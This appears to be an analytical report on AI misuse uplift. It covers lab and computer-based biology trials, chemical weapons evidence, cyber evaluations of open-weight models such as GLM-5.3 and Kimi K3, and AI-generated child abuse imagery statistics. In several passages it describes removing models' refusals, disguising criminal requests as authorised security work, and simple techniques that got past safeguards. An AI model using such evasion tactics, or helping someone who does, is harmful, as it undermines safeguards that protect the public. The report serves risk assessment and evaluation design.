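Gupta and colleagues point out that nobody carried out any of the plans in the Amazon study, so the experts who marked them had to estimate whether they would work. Even with a correct plan, a person must obtain the materials, handle them skilfully and work out what went wrong when a step fails. Much of that skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice or by watching others and find hard to put into words.

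Written tests can overstate or understate how much a model helps a beginner. The expert who writes a troubleshooting question includes the details that matter, which a beginner in a laboratory may not notice or mention to the model. But a beginner can also spend weeks asking a model about each failure, and a test made of single questions doesn't measure that help. To find out how much a model helps, researchers have to give it to some people, give others only the internet, and compare how far each group gets.

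### Early studies of written plans

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) traces the question to a 2023 classroom exercise in which chatbots gave students worrying information about pathogens within an hour. The exercise had no comparison group, so it couldn't show whether a search engine would have done just as well.

Two controlled studies followed in 2024. RAND, a policy research organisation, had 15 teams plan a biological attack, some with the internet alone and others with a language model as well. It found no statistically significant difference in how workable the two groups' plans were. OpenAI tested 100 people, half of them biologists with doctorates and half students. The benefit from its model GPT-4 was at most mild and also not statistically significant. Experts with the model scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point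 scale, and students scored 0.25 points higher.

RAND's teams used ordinary public models, which sometimes hindered them by refusing requests. OpenAI gave its participants a research version that refused less. RAND's result may therefore understate what the same models could have done with their refusals removed. Both studies are now mainly of historical interest because they tested 2023 models and had too few participants to detect a small effect.

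### The Active Site laboratory trial

The largest test of physical laboratory work comes from Active Site, a research organisation. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people five tasks that together model a viral reverse genetics workflow, a way of making a virus from its known genetic sequence. None of the tasks involved a dangerous pathogen.

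The participants had at most two weeks of experience in the relevant laboratory techniques, but most were undergraduates and half came from biological fields. All of them received four hours of training in how to use language models. A random draw then gave 76 of them the internet alone and 77 the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

In the summer of 2025, participants worked through 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They had a fully equipped laboratory and safety training, but nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use. The staff assessing the results did not know which group each sample came from, and the researchers had registered their main outcome in advance.

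The outcome measured was whether people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 with models did (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 percent). The difference was not statistically significant.

The people with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was significant either. Cell culture came closest to significance, with 68.8 percent of them completing it, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7 and 62.5 percent, and that difference was significant. However, the researchers tested several tasks in two sets of people without adjusting for the number of tests, which raises the chance of a false positive. The people with models also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner.

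Low completion rates can hide partial progress, so Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. For 21 of those steps, the completion rate was higher in the group with models. For each task, they estimated an 81 to 96 percent probability that having the models helped people get further.

After seeing the results, they also combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that people with language models would be about 1.4 times as likely to complete a typical task of this kind. The 95 percent interval, from 0.74 to 2.62, includes both a moderate disadvantage and a large benefit. The estimate is useful because it draws on far more successes than the nine in the main comparison, but it assumes that the tasks are similar enough for results on one to be evidence about the others.

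### How the participants used the models

The participants with models sent them 23 prompts a day on average, but 40 percent of them never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine. People who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at cell culture. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe in writing.

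The models gave good step-by-step instructions for cell culture. On another task, people with models requested materials sooner than the internet group but chose the right ones about equally often, because the models often got important details wrong. Over the eight weeks, people with models came to find them less helpful, while people without them increasingly thought a model would have helped.

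These observations fit the concern that beginners can't tell which parts of a confident answer are wrong, but they don't prove why the overall effect was small. Practice and better tools might help beginners with this problem, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

### What the trial could have detected

A trial's statistical power is its chance of finding a significant difference if a real effect of a given size exists. Active Site planned its trial assuming that 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the model group would complete the core tasks. At those rates, about 75 people per group would have given the trial 90 percent power. The tasks proved much harder than expected, and so few people in either group succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect by chance.

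Suppose that having a model doubled a person's chance of completing the core tasks, from 6.6 to 13.2 percent, a true difference of 6.6 percentage points. In groups of this size, the standard error, which measures how much the observed difference varies by chance, would be about 4.8 points. To be significant in a one-sided test at the usual 5 percent level, the observed difference would have to be at least 1.645 standard errors, or 7.9 points. That is larger than the true difference, so most trials of this size would not detect the doubling.

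The table repeats this calculation for three effect sizes. The last column applies a standard correction that comes closer to the stricter exact test Active Site used.

| If models multiplied the completion rate by | True rate with models | Chance of detection, normal approximation | Chance of detection, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 9.2% | 15% | 9% |
| 2 | 13.2% | 39% | 29% |
| 3 | 19.7% | 78% | 70% |

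Hong and colleagues did a similar calculation using odds (the number of successes for each failure) and found a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling.

The trial would therefore probably have missed a real 1.4-fold increase, the size that the combined analysis suggests. The internet group had five completions, so the group with models would have needed 13 for a statistically significant result. A new trial with the same completion rate would need more than 250 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling.

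"No significant difference" is thus weak evidence that the models had no effect. The interval for the main comparison runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the results are compatible with people being a quarter as likely to finish with a model as without one, or more than two and a half times as likely. The results are evidence against the very large effect that Active Site had planned to look for, at least for beginners using the models of mid-2025.

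The completion rates of 5 and 7 percent don't measure how many beginners could make a weapon. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks, and did not ask anyone to combine them into one project. A person working alone would not have these advantages, so the success rate would probably be lower. It might be higher for someone with more time, more practice with models or some training in biology.

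The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI companies that benefit from reassuring results, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. The advance registration and blind assessment reduce the room for bias, and the researchers published their analysis code.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes an earlier pilot in which people with no laboratory experience attempted a complex biological procedure, some with the internet and OpenAI's o1 and the others with the internet alone. The pilot was too small to give a statistically significant result, so it adds little to the estimate of how much models help.

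### The Scale AI and SecureBio study

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study of computer-based work, found a much larger effect. Most of the researchers work at Scale AI, which supplies training data and tests for AI, or at SecureBio. They gave beginners eight sets of biology tasks relevant to biosecurity and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Some participants could use several leading models from mid-2025, while the others had only the internet.

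Zhang and colleagues put beginners' accuracy at about 5 percent without models and just over 17 percent with them, which is roughly three and a half times as high. This is a large improvement, although the people with models still got most of the questions wrong. The headline figure of 4.16 times as accurate (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87) is strictly a ratio of odds.

| Task set | Internet only | With models | Experts without models |
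|---|---|---|---|
| Human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| Virology | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |

Reflection later used these same SecureBio tests to compare open-weight models. Beginners with models outscored experts on both tests, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison partly reflects differences in working time.

Models working alone often scored higher than the beginners who used them. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2 percent alone, while beginners with models averaged 25.3 percent. Many participants tried to check the models' answers, and some probably rejected correct ones. On one general test of very hard questions, however, the people using models beat every model working alone, though some participants had found questions from that test online.

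The models gave no measurable advantage on a long virology task. The group with them scored 53.4 percent and the group without them 58.2 percent, which Zhang and colleagues treat as similar. The researchers had given every participant the key research paper, and they suspect this removed much of the benefit of using the models, which would otherwise have helped people find and select the right source. If so, the result supports the argument that models mostly spare people the work of searching. But the evidence is weak because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and the models refused some requests.

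The study also had few participants for its eight task sets. Ten people without a science background did all the written and multiple-choice work, alternating between working with and without models. Another 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, did the long computing tasks, usually one each. Some participants already had experience testing language models, so they may have used them better than a typical beginner would. With only ten people answering many questions, the written and multiple-choice results can be good evidence about those questions, but they are much weaker evidence about how other people would do.

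### What the 89.6 percent figure means

According to the study's summary, 89.6 percent of participants with models reported little difficulty getting information that could serve harmful as well as legitimate purposes, despite the models' safeguards. But in the detailed results, this figure is the share of participants whose written responses gave no indication of difficulty. The researchers analysed those responses mainly with AI tools. A participant who never mentioned the safeguards would count, even if the models had refused requests.

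The participants were also answering test questions, most of which probably looked like ordinary science, and there is little reason for a model to refuse a question about why an experiment failed. Safeguards rarely hindered people who asked for technical help without stating a harmful purpose, but they might fail less often against someone who openly asked for a weapon.

If closed models already answer most of the technical questions a person needs to ask, removing refusals from a weaker open-weight model adds little to what that person can learn. But the modified model also answers openly harmful questions, and no company can see the conversation.

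### Why the two studies differ

The two studies gave people similar models but measured very different things.

| | Active Site | Scale AI and SecureBio |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 | 57 |
| Work | Physical laboratory tasks | Questions and design tasks on a computer |
| Time | Up to 156 hours in total | Up to 13 hours on the longest tasks |
| Measure of success | Completing three core tasks | Giving accurate answers |
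| Result with the internet only | 6.6% | About 5% |
| Result with models | 5.2% | Just over 17% |

In the computer-based study, a participant could succeed by copying a correct answer from a model. In the laboratory, the participant also had to understand the answer, find the right materials and carry out the step properly, and a small mistake could ruin days of work.

The internet may also be a better substitute for a model in laboratory work than on written tests. A video can show how to hold and move equipment, while a specialist test question may have no single web page that answers it. Models have a greater advantage over the internet when someone has to combine facts from many sources, as the written tests require.

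Low statistical power in Active Site's study explains part of the contrast. Its finding of no significant difference is compatible with a useful gain from the models, so the two studies do not contradict each other. Chan and colleagues advise against comparing the two studies' estimates directly, since one measures analysis on a computer and the other measures physical work.

Some researchers think the laboratory results are too reassuring. According to a later analysis that Chan and colleagues describe, people overstate the barrier of tacit knowledge, and current leading models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from commercially made DNA. That would be a serious advance on the models in the Active Site trial, which often gave wrong details. But only another laboratory trial could show how many beginners would succeed by following such guidance.

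Chan and colleagues suggest that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more than beginners, because they can ask more precise questions and recognise poor answers. An organised group can also pool its skills. Neither study shows what such trained people or groups could do with a model in a laboratory.

### What carries over to modified Llama and Gemma

No published trial seems to compare people using a modified open-weight model with people using only the internet. The Beam trial comes closest, but it had no internet-only group. In 2024, Meta had pairs of people plan a fictitious biological or chemical attack with or without Llama 3. Meta reported no significant uplift over the internet, but that exercise also ended with written plans.

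The Active Site trial provides an indirect upper limit on how much the models that the Financial Times altered could help a beginner with ordinary laboratory work. Its participants used Claude Opus 4, o3, Gemini 2.5 and, towards the end, GPT-5, all of which are more capable than Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3. Removing refusals does not add knowledge, so a modified Llama 3.3 should help no more than those models did, and probably less.

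This reasoning works only if safeguards did not hold the stronger models back. Active Site had the companies' safety classifiers switched off, but these are separate programs that screen requests and replies, so the models still had their refusal training. However, the participants asked about harmless laboratory work, which a model rarely has reason to refuse. The trial therefore did little to test the one clear advantage of a modified model, which is that its user can state a harmful aim and get tailored advice.

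The limit is also loose, because the trial could not rule out a doubling of the completion rate. It applies to Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3, not to every model that someone could modify today. The best open-weight models of 2026 are probably more capable than the models Active Site tested, so a trial of a modified Kimi K3 might give a quite different result.

The results of the computer-based study are harder to apply to modified open models. A modified Llama could probably help beginners with some of the same questions, but it would make more mistakes. Participants could also compare several models and use a research tool that searched the web and wrote reports, which someone running a single modified model offline could not do.

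Even a precise estimate of uplift would cover only part of the risk. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, break the expected harm from misuse into three factors:

*expected harm = number of attempts × chance that each succeeds × harm from each success*

The trials measure something related to the second factor, the chance of success. A modified model could also affect the first, the number of attempts, for instance if privacy and encouragement led more people to try. If attempts doubled and the chance of success stayed the same, expected harm would double. Anterola and colleagues tried to use this approach to set a numerical danger threshold for biology but found the evidence insufficient.

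A better trial would randomly assign people to use the internet alone, the internet with the original open-weight model, or the internet with the modified version. Comparing the modified-model group with the internet-only group would measure the modified model's uplift, and comparing it with the original-model group would show how much removing the refusals added. The tasks would have to use harmless materials, so the second comparison would need some harmless requests that the original model refuses. Recording how far each person got, as Active Site did, would also provide much more information than counting the few who finished.

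### Chemical weapons

Results from biology don't automatically apply to chemical weapons. A chemical doesn't reproduce, so the harm depends heavily on how much someone can make and spread. The materials, equipment and skills also differ, and a model may give more accurate answers about one field than the other.

Gupta and colleagues ran the largest relevant trial and analysed its chemical and biological parts separately. The chemical part had 137 people who had taken at least one college course in chemistry or a related subject but had not completed a degree in it. The biological part had 139 people with a similar level of training in biology.

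| | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| Material uplift by the study's standard | No | No |
| Instruction rated expert-level or better | 69% | 19% |
| Estimated chance of delivering the weapon | 11% | 7% |
| Estimated chance of mass casualties | 11% | 2.6% |

The last two rows are cautious averages of the experts' estimates for plans written with the model. For each row, the researchers averaged the estimates separately by type of expert (scientific or operational) and type of plan (new or revised), then used the lowest average. The experts did not observe anyone attempting the plans, so the percentages are useful mainly for comparing the two fields, not as forecasts.

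The model's chemical advice impressed the experts far more than its biological advice, but it did not measurably improve the scientific parts of people's plans. It did help people improve the practical, non-scientific parts of plans they had already written, although not by enough to meet the study's standard.

That standard was strict, partly because the researchers corrected for making many comparisons, so the test could have missed a real but smaller gain in the chemical plans. The model was also closed, so the results apply only indirectly to Llama and Gemma.

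Most other published evidence on chemistry comes from multiple-choice questions. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) describes using 408 such questions, a set of chemical images and separate studies with people. *Beam Model Technical Report* relies only on a multiple-choice proxy benchmark for its chemical assessment, though not for its biological one.

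There appears to be no chemical equivalent of the Active Site trial, in which beginners do physical work with and without a model. It is therefore unknown whether the strong ratings for chemical instruction would lead to success in the laboratory, where much of the models' advantage in biology seems to have disappeared. The modified Gemma 3 answered the Financial Times' question about a toxic chemical, and this is the area with the least evidence about how much such an answer would help a beginner.

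## Malware and hacking: measuring what a modified model can carry out

Code is easier to test than a plan for a weapon. A tester can run a program on an isolated machine to see whether it works, without relying on experts' estimates. A criminal can also test it this way and, if it fails, show the model the error and ask for another attempt. A beginner therefore needs less skill at spotting mistakes than one working in a laboratory. The finished program requires no materials or manual skill and can be copied for free.

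To profit from working malware, a criminal still has to get it onto other people's computers, avoid detection and turn what it steals into money.

### The card-stealing script

The Financial Times reported that a modified Gemma 3 produced code for stealing card details. This is an easy task, because much of such a script is ordinary web programming and criminals have used similar scripts for years. To judge whether the example shows a serious capability, a reader would need to know whether the code works, does anything that existing tools don't, and gets past ordinary defences.

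Running the code against a mock shop with invented card numbers would show whether it works. To judge whether it is new, testers would also need to compare it with public code, since a working copy of a widely available script saves its user little more than a search. If they checked only whether the code works, they would mistake copying for skill. In tests by the security company Irregular, described in The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory although the company had told it not to.

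To check the remaining point, testers can run the code on an isolated machine with up-to-date security software and record whether the software reacts. There is some reason to expect a reaction. *Frontier AI Cyber Capabilities*, an unsigned online summary of advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, reports that AI-driven attacks currently set off noticeable alerts where an organisation has effective monitoring. The advice adds that such weaknesses are not permanent, and they don't help a small business that has no monitoring.

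### The same skills serve attack and defence

Security staff attack their own systems to find weaknesses before criminals do, and they often write the same code criminals would to prove that a flaw is real. The owner's permission makes this work lawful, but a model can't verify it, and a request to test a server reads the same with or without that permission.

This gives defenders a strong reason to want capable open-weight models. Tse and colleagues point out that defenders can adapt these models and run them on their own infrastructure to look for vulnerabilities and respond to incidents, which makes them less dependent on a few closed providers. They also avoid sending an outside company a description of their weaknesses.

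O'Brien and colleagues filtered hazardous biology out of their training text with little loss of the model's general abilities. Doing the same for hacking would be much harder, because the knowledge needed to break software overlaps heavily with the knowledge needed to write and repair it.

However, attackers and defenders may not benefit at the same speed, because users remain exposed after a developer fixes a flaw until the fix reaches them. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received them, at roughly $1,000 per release. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes this as a controlled test in which the model worked autonomously, and notes that the browser has more than 200 million users.

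The result is much stronger evidence of misuse capability than a card-stealing script, because the attacks worked on real software that many people use. But Firefox's developers had already found and fixed the flaws, so the test shows how quickly and cheaply a model can exploit a known weakness, not whether it could have discovered one.

### From code snippets to simulated networks

Testers use several kinds of test, and the more realistic ones cost more to build and run.

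| Test | What the model has to do | What the result leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Graded snippet | Write a short piece of code for a person or another model to mark | Whether the code runs, and every later step |
| Capture-the-flag exercise | Solve a self-contained puzzle to find hidden text | Choosing a target and linking many steps together |
| Exploit development | Turn a known flaw in real software into a working attack | Finding the flaw and reaching a victim |
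| Simulated network | Work through a chain of steps across many machines | Getting in at the start and, usually, defenders who respond |

The newspaper's example and Alice's malware prompts are graded snippets. Capture-the-flag exercises, like those OpenAI used for gpt-oss, are more objective because the model either finds the hidden text or doesn't. But they reveal that there is a flaw to find, which an attacker often doesn't know.

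Success on separate exercises can give a misleading impression of how a model would do on a whole attack. Anterola and colleagues calculate the chance that an attack succeeds by multiplying the chances of its stages, each on the condition that the earlier stages worked:

*chance of success = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ*

Failures compound across the steps of an attack, as they do in a procedure that depends on many facts. In a 32-step attack, a model that completes each step 95 percent of the time would finish about 19 percent of the time (0.95³²), and one that completes each step 99 percent of the time would finish about 72 percent of the time. Real attackers can often retry a failed step or find another route, so the true difference between the two models may be smaller.

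The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has built The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines that takes 32 steps to work through. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), used the network to test the open-weight model Kimi K3 shortly before the planned release of its weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also reports ExploitBench, an exploit-development test covering 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser.

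Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the simulated network on average, compared with step 11 for the earlier open-weight model GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole network in one of ten attempts. On ExploitBench, it never managed to run code of the attacker's choice on the target, which is the most serious outcome. The most capable models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

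*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* cites the ExploitBench result as a sign that alarm about open-weight models may exceed the threat. That is a fair reading of one test, but an attacker targeting small businesses may not need to break into Chrome. The same assessment also found that Kimi K3 could take over a small, weakly defended network by itself once someone gave it access.

GLM-5.3, released in August 2026, weakened the case further. According to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026), Anthropic found that it produced complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts (12 percent) on ExploitBench. Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that Anthropic has restricted because it fears misuse, produced 56 (14 percent). The difference is too small to show which model is better. The result also does not show that GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models of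 August, since AISI and CAISI had recorded scores much higher than 14 percent for those models in July, though possibly with a different set-up.

Anthropic competes with Z.AI, the company behind GLM-5.3, and has an interest in showing that open rivals are dangerous, but Irregular also found the model strong in a separate test. GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten, though the assessments were not identical.

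Even a complete success in a simulated network is weak evidence that a model could succeed against a well-defended one. The Last Ones has no defenders who respond, no penalty for setting off alerts, and a route its designers deliberately included. It is easier than the "reasonably hardened targets" in OpenAI's threshold for "High" cyber capability, which Anterola and colleagues quote and which includes automating whole operations against such targets. Anterola and colleagues call The Last Ones the best public proxy for this kind of autonomous ability, but warn that it doesn't directly estimate how often real crimes would succeed.

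### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The most detailed public comparison is AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026. It covers two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. For each, AISI looked for closed models with similar results and counted the months between the release dates.

AISI used two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or working out what unfamiliar software does. Eighteen were suitable for a technically trained person with little security experience, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner and eight for an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task, each of up to 2.5 million tokens. The other was a set of simulated networks, including The Last Ones, on which each model had ten runs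 of up to 100 million tokens.

| | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | Similar to Claude Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier |
| The Last Ones | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5, released just under 7 months earlier | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |
| Estimated cost of one network run | $46 | $1.19 |

AISI estimated an overall lag of 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it had measured internally for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The estimate fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro. On the simulated network, V4-Pro did worse than a seven-month-old model that wasn't among the leaders in hacking, so it trailed the best closed models by more than seven months.

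The network result is also harder to interpret. A model may stall because it can't break into the next machine or because it loses track of a long job, and the number of steps it completed doesn't show which. AISI treats this comparison as weaker evidence than the short tasks because the comparison covers few networks.

V4-Pro's lower cost could partly make up for its weaker performance. A full network run cost about $85 with either Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, enough for an attacker to buy about 70 runs with V4-Pro. But extra runs help only if the model has some chance of success. These figures are also based on the developers' advertised prices, not what AISI paid.

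Later estimates for GLM-5.3 disagree. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI, put its lag at around four months, while *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) used a combined index from Epoch AI and found a longer lag. An uneven pace of progress could explain much of the disagreement, because a small difference in scores can change the lag by two months. According to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview, which dates from April 2026, was around seven months ahead of the trend on this index. If GLM-5.3 matches that model, its lag is about four months. If it falls slightly short, the nearest match is a model from around February, and the lag is about six months.

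AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber results, and CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 support that warning. CAISI found the model's cyber ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, from February 2026, which agrees with AISI's result. But it found the model's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, so the lag was about two months longer for general ability than for hacking. Neither comparison measures how far a modified GLM-5.2 would trail in biology or chemistry.

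### Converting the lag into task length

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates how fast models are improving, which helps translate a lag in months into a difference in capability. AISI estimated how long a human expert would need for each of its short tasks, then calculated the length of task that each model could complete 80 percent of the time. This was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the figure for the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024.

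If this trend held steadily, an open-weight model that trailed by a given number of months could handle this share of the best closed model's task length:

*share = 2^(−lag ÷ doubling time)*

With a lag of 4 months, an open-weight model would be able to do tasks 2^(−4/4.7), or about 55 percent, as long as those the best closed model can do. With a lag of 7 months, the figure is about 36 percent. If the best closed model could reliably do tasks that take an expert an hour, the open-weight model could do tasks of about 33 minutes with the 4-month lag and 21 minutes with the 7-month lag.

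The answer depends on the doubling time. AISI's estimate varied between 4.1 and 5.0 months when it left out one model at a time. In November 2025, its estimate was 8 months. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports an estimate of 5.7 months by Lyptus Research, which tested ten professional security experts for comparison.

| Doubling time | Share with a 4-month lag | Share with a 7-month lag |
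|---|---|---|
| 4.1 months | 51% | 31% |
| 4.7 months | 55% | 36% |
| 5.7 months | 61% | 43% |
| 8 months | 71% | 55% |

The calculation is also inconsistent because the doubling time comes from the short tasks, while the 7-month lag comes from the simulated networks. On the short tasks alone, the lags were 4 months for GLM-5.2 and 5 months for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which give shares of about 55 and 48 percent.

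The larger problem is that the newest closed models, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (both from April 2026), did much better than a 4.7-month doubling time would predict. AISI didn't yet know whether they were exceptions or the start of faster progress. When GLM-5.2 came out in June, the best closed models were therefore further ahead than the calculation assumes, and GLM-5.2's true share was probably below 55 percent. Nobody can say how much further ahead they were, because these two models solved nearly all of AISI's longest tasks. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12, so the test is too easy to measure the models' limits.

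The shares also depend on the 2.5-million-token limit, which AISI imposed to keep results comparable over time. The limit lowers every model's score, and recent models gain the most when it is raised. Only cost would limit how many tokens an attacker could use.

These percentages don't measure danger directly, because a model that can handle only half the task length of the best one may still manage every task that a particular crime requires. The lag does give defenders with access to the best closed models time to look for weaknesses before similar ability becomes available without safeguards. Z.AI tried to add a little more time by holding back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

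### How much refusals matter

Refusals barely affected these tests. AISI reports that safeguards largely didn't interfere with its tests of open-weight models. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused short tasks but complied when AISI repeated them a few times. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits, and GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's offensive tasks. The original gpt-oss had never refused OpenAI's hacking exercises either.

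Removing refusals would change little for this kind of work. The choice of model matters far more, and an unmodified GLM-5.3 is almost certainly a more capable hacking tool than a modified Llama 3.3. A company that releases a highly capable open-weight model may create most of the hacking risk before anyone alters its safeguards, which headlines about modified models can obscure.

However, these tests give a one-sided picture of refusals. An exercise in a simulated network looks like routine, authorised security work, whereas a request for a program to steal card details is openly criminal. Alice's results show how differently models treat such requests. Before alteration, its six models answered 32 of 120 malware prompts. The "uncensored" control, one of the six, received 20 of those prompts, so the five safety-trained models must have answered between 12 and 32 of their 100. After alteration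 they answered at least 99, a rise of at least 67 percentage points.

That range is also higher than the 5.8 percent of all requests that the same models answered before they were altered. The unaltered models refused malware requests less often than requests on Alice's other topics on average, as one would expect when harmful requests resemble legitimate ones. They still refused most of the openly criminal prompts.

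Refusals matter even more with closed models, because the company controls the surrounding system. When AISI and CAISI compared Kimi K3 with American closed models, they had the closed models' system-level safeguards switched off to reduce refusals and measure the models' full ability. The public gets those models with the safeguards on. The need to switch them off is indirect evidence that they hinder hacking, but the published assessment doesn't show by how much, because it gives no scores with them on.

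A provider can also notice patterns across several requests, such as a customer repeatedly rewording a rejected request. The tests of ability don't measure this.

A skilled attacker probably gains little from a modified model if they can present each step as ordinary security work, a tactic similar to the cover stories in Tech Against Terrorism's pilot. A beginner may not know how to divide a crime into harmless-looking parts and may ask for the whole thing. But a beginner is also less likely to be able to run one of the largest models or use what it produces.

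A skilled attacker can alter a model without losing much of its capability, though. Kumari reports that Anthropic modified GLM-5.3 and found that its refusals were weaker but it still performed most of its normal tasks. Anthropic also found that fairly simple techniques could get past the original model's safeguards.

To separate the effect of refusals from that of ability, a tester could give the original and modified models the same task in two versions, one presented as authorised security work and one with a stated criminal purpose, and run the code they produce. If both models succeed equally often with the authorised wording, the modification has added nothing for an attacker who disguises the request. If the modified model succeeds more often with the criminal wording, the difference shows how much the refusals were protecting against people who ask openly.

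## Child sexual exploitation: when the output itself is the harm

Sexual material about children can do harm as soon as it exists, whereas an answer about a weapon or a computer network does harm only if somebody acts on it. In *Direct disclosure has limited impact on AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, Stanford researchers Pfefferkorn and Meinhardt contrast this material with other synthetic content, which they say causes harm only when people share it.

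Uplift is therefore a poor measure of this harm. If a modified model produces an abuse image and its user could have found a similar one elsewhere, the uplift is zero. But there is now one more such image, and it may show a real child whom nobody had depicted that way before. The compliance rate comes much closer to measuring the harm.

### Stories, images and advice

The Irish Times reported that the altered Gemma 3 wrote stories. Gemma 3 can read pictures, but both it and Llama 3.3 produce only text, so neither of the newspaper's models could have made an image.

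Most of the documented harm involves image and video models, which people alter differently from language models. A language model refuses in words, whereas many image models draw whatever the prompt describes unless a separate filter blocks it. The British government's factsheet on child abuse material, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), describes offenders who train ordinary image models further on abuse imagery or on the likeness of a particular child, then sell the results. That training can add abilities, so the Gemma test doesn't show how dangerous an altered image model could be.

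Advice on grooming or blackmailing a child is more like advice on malware, because the harm depends on someone using it, so uplift is a sensible measure. According to the factsheet, offenders already exchange such techniques on forums, so a model may add little for forum members but more for others. Child-protection specialists would be the natural graders.

### What the counts include

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity that finds child sexual abuse imagery online and gets it removed. In 2025 it assessed 8,029 realistic AI-made images and videos of child sexual abuse, including 3,443 videos, according to its *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026). IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026) reports that the total was 14 percent higher than in 2024. For the first half of 2026, IBTimes UK's *UK Strikes Back Against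 AI Child Abuse With Tough New Rules Threatening* (2026) reports an IWF figure of 6,310 images.

The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) receives reports from technology companies and the public in the United States. The table combines NCMEC's count with the IWF's.

| | 2024 | 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-made still images assessed by the IWF | About 7,000 | 4,586 | 6,310 |
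| AI-made videos assessed by the IWF | 13 | 3,443 | – |
| Reports to the IWF containing such material | 193 | 491 | – |
| Reports to NCMEC involving generative AI | 67,000 | More than 400,000 | – |

The IWF's 2025 total of AI-generated images and videos was a record, up 14 percent from the year before. The number of still images fell by about a third, so the whole increase came from videos, which had barely existed a year earlier. IWF's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) gives a larger figure, 154 percent, because it counts reports containing AI material rather than individual images and videos.

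These totals also depend on where analysts look. AISI's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* cites an IWF finding of 3,512 AI-made images on one dark-web forum in one month. AI material is still a small part of the problem. The *Internet Watch Foundation Annual Report 2025* lists 311,610 reports confirmed to contain or lead to abuse material, more than 600 for every one with realistic AI material.

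NCMEC originally counted 1.5 million AI-related reports for 2025, but 1.1 million of them came from Amazon and contained no information that anyone could act on. A later version of NCMEC's *Generative AI* page leaves those out and gives "more than 400,000". Only about 7,000 of these reports concerned users who had generated or possessed AI-made abuse material. More than 12,000 concerned abuse material that companies had found in training data, and 30,000 concerned attempts to generate it.

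Childlight, a research institute in Edinburgh, compared the 400,000 with NCMEC's 4,700 reports in 2023 and announced a rise of more than 8,400 percent. Its data director, Debi Fry, told IBTimes UK that better detection and reporting might explain some of the increase.

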